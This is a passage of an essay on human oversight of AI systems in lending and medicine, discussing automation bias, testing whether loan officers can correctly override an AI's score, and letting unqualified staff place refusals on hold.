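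Green's proposal could fail in the same way as the oversight he criticises, because a committee that approves a 200-page justification may understand it no better than the officer understands the score. The proposal also suits governments better than banks, which have no obvious public body to vote on their software, although a financial regulator could ask for the same evidence. It would still make one important improvement, since the institution that chose the system, and can change it, would have to show that oversight works before anyone relied on it.

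*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, proposes that rules should require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override the system, not merely to be present. It argues that people keep this ability only through practice, and that they lose that practice when AI does the work. It cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors around 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, although they had the information to catch the mistake. The article recommends regular practice without the AI, as pilots practise without autopilot. The EDPS checklist likewise recommends testing staff's decisions without the system.

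Practice alone wouldn't show that an officer has this ability. She might judge loans well unaided but still defer to a high-risk score, or override too many sound recommendations. The inserted files test this more directly, because she decides with the score in front of her. If the bank's AI is right 90% of the time, she should pass only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a bad recommendation as a sound one.

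In some jobs, hardly anyone would pass. The physicians in Microsoft's study of difficult diagnoses, for example, were right far less often than the AI. A hospital whose doctors were that much less accurate than its AI would mislead patients if it presented a doctor's signature as protection against the AI's errors. It would have to justify using the AI by the AI's own record, with audits and a way for patients to appeal, or not use it.

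A bank could let every officer put a refusal on hold and add a missing fact, since a mistaken hold delays the decision by only a few days, but let only those who had passed the test reverse the score. Even if the officer who knew about the roadworks hadn't passed, she could stop the refusal from going out until someone who had passed read her note.
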